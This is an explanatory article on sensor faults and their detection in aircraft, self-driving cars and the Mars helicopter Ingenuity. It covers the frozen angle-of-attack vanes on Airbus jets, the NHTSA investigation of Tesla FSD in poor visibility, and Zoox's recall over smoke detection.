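On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was about to return the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand, and the pilots were running a series of system checks. One was meant to show that the flight control software would prevent a stall.

A wing stalls when its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. The A320 measures this angle with three movable vanes on the fuselage. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the vanes. In tests, French accident investigators found that a high-pressure water jet can force enough water into a sensor to block it when the water freezes (David and Sartorius, 2011, *Hands across the sea*).

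Sensors 1 and 2 froze during the cruise, about 40 minutes before the crash. Albright, a pilot who reproduces the investigators' findings on a website, gives the frozen readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both were normal for cruising flight and nearly equal, so the aircraft's monitoring gave the crew no warning, and the stall protection could no longer work.

The fault also corrupted the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays. At a constant weight, lift is proportional to *V*²(α − α₀), where *V* is the airspeed, α is the angle of attack and α₀ is the angle that gives no lift. If the wing can safely reach an angle α_lim, the lowest safe speed is

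*V*_lim = *V* √[(α − α₀)/(α_lim − α₀)].

When the α sensor is working, measured α rises as the aircraft slows down, and *V*_lim stays the same. If the α reading is frozen, the square root is constant, so the displayed limit falls in proportion to the airspeed. If the root is 0.6, the display shows a limit of 120 knots at an airspeed of 200 knots and 59 knots at an airspeed of 99 knots, so the aircraft can never slow down to the displayed limit.

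The pilots made the check at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual specifies 14,000. They reduced thrust and waited for the protection to act. At 99 knots the stall warning sounded instead. David and Sartorius note that the warning sounded close to the theoretical stall angle, which shows that the third sensor was working.

The captain added thrust and pushed the nose down. But the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to its full nose-up position while the aircraft was slowing. A change of control mode then switched the trim off. The stabiliser and the thrust together raised the nose to 57 degrees. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

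### Checks that could have exposed the frozen pair

One check on the A320 detected the inconsistency. A flight computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another computer subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The difference between the two is a residual, like those in a Kalman filter. With the angle frozen and the flaps unchanged, slowing from 250 to 200 knots lowers the first estimate by 36%, because lift depends on the square of the speed. The system displayed "CHECK GW" (gross weight), but the crew did not notice it.

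The vane readings can also be checked against the aircraft's attitude. In still air with the wings level, the angle of attack equals the pitch angle minus the flight path angle. When the stall warning sounded, the pitch was 18.6 degrees. The aircraft had lost 30 feet in the previous seven seconds, so its path was about 1.4 degrees below horizontal. The angle of attack was therefore about 20 degrees, but two vanes still read about 4 degrees. Vane readings need a correction for the airflow around the fuselage, but no such correction explains why the two vanes did not move.

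The check programme also listed minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight. The pilots could have stopped the test at those speeds without relying on any angle-of-attack sensor. The French investigators attribute the accident to this improvised, low-altitude test as well as to the blocked sensors, so better fault detection would have removed one of several causes.

### An automatic descent near Pamplona

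Six years later, two sensors froze in the same way on an Airbus A321 carrying 109 people, and this time the protection activated when it should not have. The German investigators' interim report, BFU (2015), explains the sensor readings and the computers' logic.

The A321 took off from Bilbao on 5 November 2014. Eight minutes later, in air at −35 °C, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze, and the calculated angle stayed at about 4.5 degrees. The stall protection activates at a lower angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. By the time the aircraft was flying at 0.675 times that speed, the activation angle had fallen to 4.2 degrees.

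The frozen value was already above the limit, but the autopilot has an extra margin of one degree. The co-pilot saw that the displayed speed limits looked wrong and reasonably disengaged the autopilot. This removed the margin, and the protection immediately pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute. The captain stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet by pulling the control stick fully back, then had to keep pulling to hold the aircraft level.

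A full pull could help only because the software lets the pilot demand a somewhat larger angle, in this case 5.8 degrees. That maximum also falls as speed increases. If it had fallen below the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees, even a full pull might not have stopped the descent. Airbus warned operators of this danger a month later.

The computers compare each sensor with the average of all three and reject one that differs by more than a threshold. If the two frozen sensors read 4.5 degrees and the working one correctly reads 1.5, the average is 3.5, so each frozen sensor is 1 degree away and the working one is 2 degrees away. When two sensors give the same reading, the third is always twice as far from the average as they are, so if two sensors share a fault, the working one is the first to exceed the threshold.

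That happened here, but only 62 seconds after the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. When the descent began, all three sensors still passed the check. The working sensor could not prevent the descent, because the computers use only sensors 1 and 2 for later calculations as long as both pass. The same rule would explain why a working third sensor did not keep the protection active at Perpignan.

### Finding the fault from the ground

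The A321's systems rejected sensor 3 and showed a fault message for it. The crew switched off the sensor's air data unit, the computer that processes its readings. Nothing changed, so they switched it back on. Switching the unit off was a useful test of the diagnosis, since removing the cause of a problem should have some effect.

The aircraft had automatically sent all three angle-of-attack values to the airline's technicians seven minutes after the descent began. About 40 minutes later, the technicians suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the flight controls changed to a mode without this protection, and the captain no longer had to pull. The crew had flown with the fault for 55 minutes since disengaging the autopilot, and they landed safely.

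Switching off unit 2 made the aircraft controllable by disabling the protection, which needs more than one source. The flight controls still had no correct reading, because the computers had already rejected unit 3 and the sensor of unit 1, the only unit left, was still frozen.

An emergency directive by EASA (2012) had already told crews of some A320-family aircraft to keep one air data unit on and switch off the other two if the nose keeps dropping despite a full pull on the stick. Crews can switch off any two, so the procedure is useful even when nobody knows which sensor is wrong. However, the aircraft then loses its automatic protection against a real stall. The A321 crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook, and in December 2014 Airbus and EASA introduced one for the whole family.

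The sensor manufacturer later examined all three sensors and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. Inspection after landing can miss this kind of fault because the ice melts, so recorded readings are better evidence. To help estimate how often such an incident might occur, the BFU collected analyses in which airlines had searched past flights for sensors with implausibly constant values.

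### When every source becomes unreliable

Ice can also make sensor readings disagree. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system responded as designed by rejecting the unreliable data, disengaging the autopilot and automatic thrust, and changing to a control mode with fewer protections. The aircraft descended into the ocean, and all 228 people on board died.

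In this case, the check detected the bad data, but the response failed, leaving the pilots to fly manually without reliable airspeed. A drone with nobody on board needs a prepared alternative, such as holding a known combination of pitch and thrust until the readings recover.

As with altimeters on a shared tube, more sensors of the same kind would not have solved any of these three cases. Independent estimates, such as an angle of attack calculated from pitch and flight path, are more useful. Deliberately falsified readings can also resemble a shared fault if they make several sensors agree on a wrong value.

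### Cameras without a second type of sensor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a driver must supervise, relies only on cameras to detect the road and other vehicles. When Tesla began to remove radar in mid-2021, it introduced a *degradation detection system*, software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating four crashes involving Tesla's FSD in poor visibility. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis of the degradation detection system, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA also planned to examine six more incidents that may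 be related.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or it gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A camera-only car cannot check its cameras against another type of sensor. Suppose fog hides a stationary car 80 metres ahead. In a vehicle that also has radar, an alarm can be raised if the radar detects an object there and the cameras do not. In a camera-only car, the object detector gives the same output for the hidden car as for an empty road. The degradation detector then has to recognise the fog from the images, a separate task from recognising cars.

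The nine crashes don't show that radar would have prevented them. Radar has errors of its own, and software still has to decide which sensor to trust. NHTSA is examining the question, and in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, it asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it describes as apparently relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

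The number of crashes also cannot be turned into a failure rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. In its July letter, NHTSA requests the monthly mileage in each driving mode, but calculating a rate for fog or glare would also require the distance driven in those conditions.

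### Warnings that come too late

A degradation alarm has to come before the danger is visible. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) covers 45 metres before braking starts and another 64 before it stops. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, the driver therefore needs the warning at least 109 metres away, which is 3.6 seconds of travel at the original speed. A distracted driver who takes five seconds to react needs 214 metres.

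If fog limits the cameras' view to 60 metres, a warning issued only once the obstacle is visible comes too late for either driver, so the software has to react to the fog itself. It could also slow the car, since even the driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop within 60 metres only from speeds of about 20 metres a second (73 km/h) or less.

NHTSA's July letter contains 24 numbered requests, and several concern this sequence of events. It asks Tesla for the time between:

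- the first appearance of an obscured view and the system's recognition of it;
- recognition and the decision to keep driving or disengage;
- detection and any alert to the driver;
- the alert and disengagement.

A detector may perform well at one of these steps even when the whole sequence takes too long. A high detection rate in a laboratory would not show whether the driver had time to brake.

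In the letter, NHTSA also asks for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, and for counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. It asks about software changes since April 2023 that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether any of them increased missed detections, as a higher threshold usually does.

These requests indicate that at least part of the system is a trained classifier. NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the training, validation and test data for two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Like other classifiers trained on labelled examples, the system may fail to detect conditions that its examples don't include.

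An alert also has to get the driver's attention. According to the letter, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and requests any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. Based on the circumstances of the nine crashes, the agency suggests that drivers may not have known that FSD could no longer detect hazards reliably, or that they were responsible for intervening.

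### Tesla's position and the state of the investigation

Tesla has changed the degradation detector since the crashes. It began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it told NHTSA about a fatal crash that happened in November 2023. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

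When it upgraded the investigation, NHTSA noted Tesla's public statement that a technique the company calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Better processing of the camera signal could plausibly help with glare, but it is less likely to help in dense fog or dust, which scatters light before it reaches the camera. The July letter requests test results for the technique and a list of the vehicles that use it.

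Tesla's public statements are much more confident than NHTSA's findings. The letter quotes a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this matches what the system can do. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the probe's upgrade, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

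NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter. The agency must do an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The upgrade is therefore a serious step, but it does not mean the agency has found the cars defective.

### Smoke at a fire scene

Amazon-owned Zoox recalled robotaxis after one drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke in Las Vegas on 20 June 2026. There were no traffic cones around the scene. The robotaxi, which had nobody inside, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it backwards, and first responders placed cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt.

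Zoox recalled 105 vehicles because their software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes, according to its filing with NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). The company first strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires, then released new software on 15 July.

The filing shows that the vehicle reacted only after it had entered the scene, but not what each sensor measured or whether any anomaly detector raised an alarm. The hard braking prevented a worse outcome but left the vehicle standing where emergency crews were working. The remote operator could resolve the situation because the vehicle was stationary, the connection worked and there was room to reverse.

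Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, but records from a fleet of 105 vehicles are weak evidence of how often a larger fleet would encounter smoke. The wider problem of interference with emergency crews is not rare. A week before Zoox announced the recall, the top US auto safety official said there was a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

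Keeping vehicles away from known fires is a fixed check on operating conditions that doesn't depend on recognising smoke, so it can work even when the vehicle's sensors or software fail. But somebody has to report the fire before the vehicle arrives, so the vehicle still needs a smoke detector for the first few minutes of an emergency.

### Featureless sand on Mars

On the last flight of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, the camera worked, but the sand had too few features to track. This was a failure of the navigation method, not of a learned anomaly detector.

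A gradual fall in the number of features the software can track is a warning that the velocity estimate is becoming less reliable, even before the estimate looks wrong. A check on the estimated velocity alone could miss the problem, because a few false matches between images can produce a plausible velocity.

Even if the helicopter had detected the shortage in flight, it would have had few options. It could not use GPS, and an IMU alone is accurate only briefly. Even in Mars's weaker gravity, a one-degree tilt error puts the velocity estimate off by 0.65 metres per second after ten seconds. Landing immediately limits the error, but the ground below may slope steeply, as it did on Flight 72.

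Checking the route before take-off would leave more choices. Images from earlier flights can show where the ground has too little texture, and the planner can avoid those areas or keep the flight short enough to return to better terrain. Ingenuity's rough landing on Flight 70 was a warning that the ground had too little texture. A delivery drone that uses a downward camera could apply the same check to snow, calm water or freshly laid asphalt. If it also has GPS, it can cross these surfaces, provided the autopilot gives the camera's velocity estimate less weight when few features are visible.
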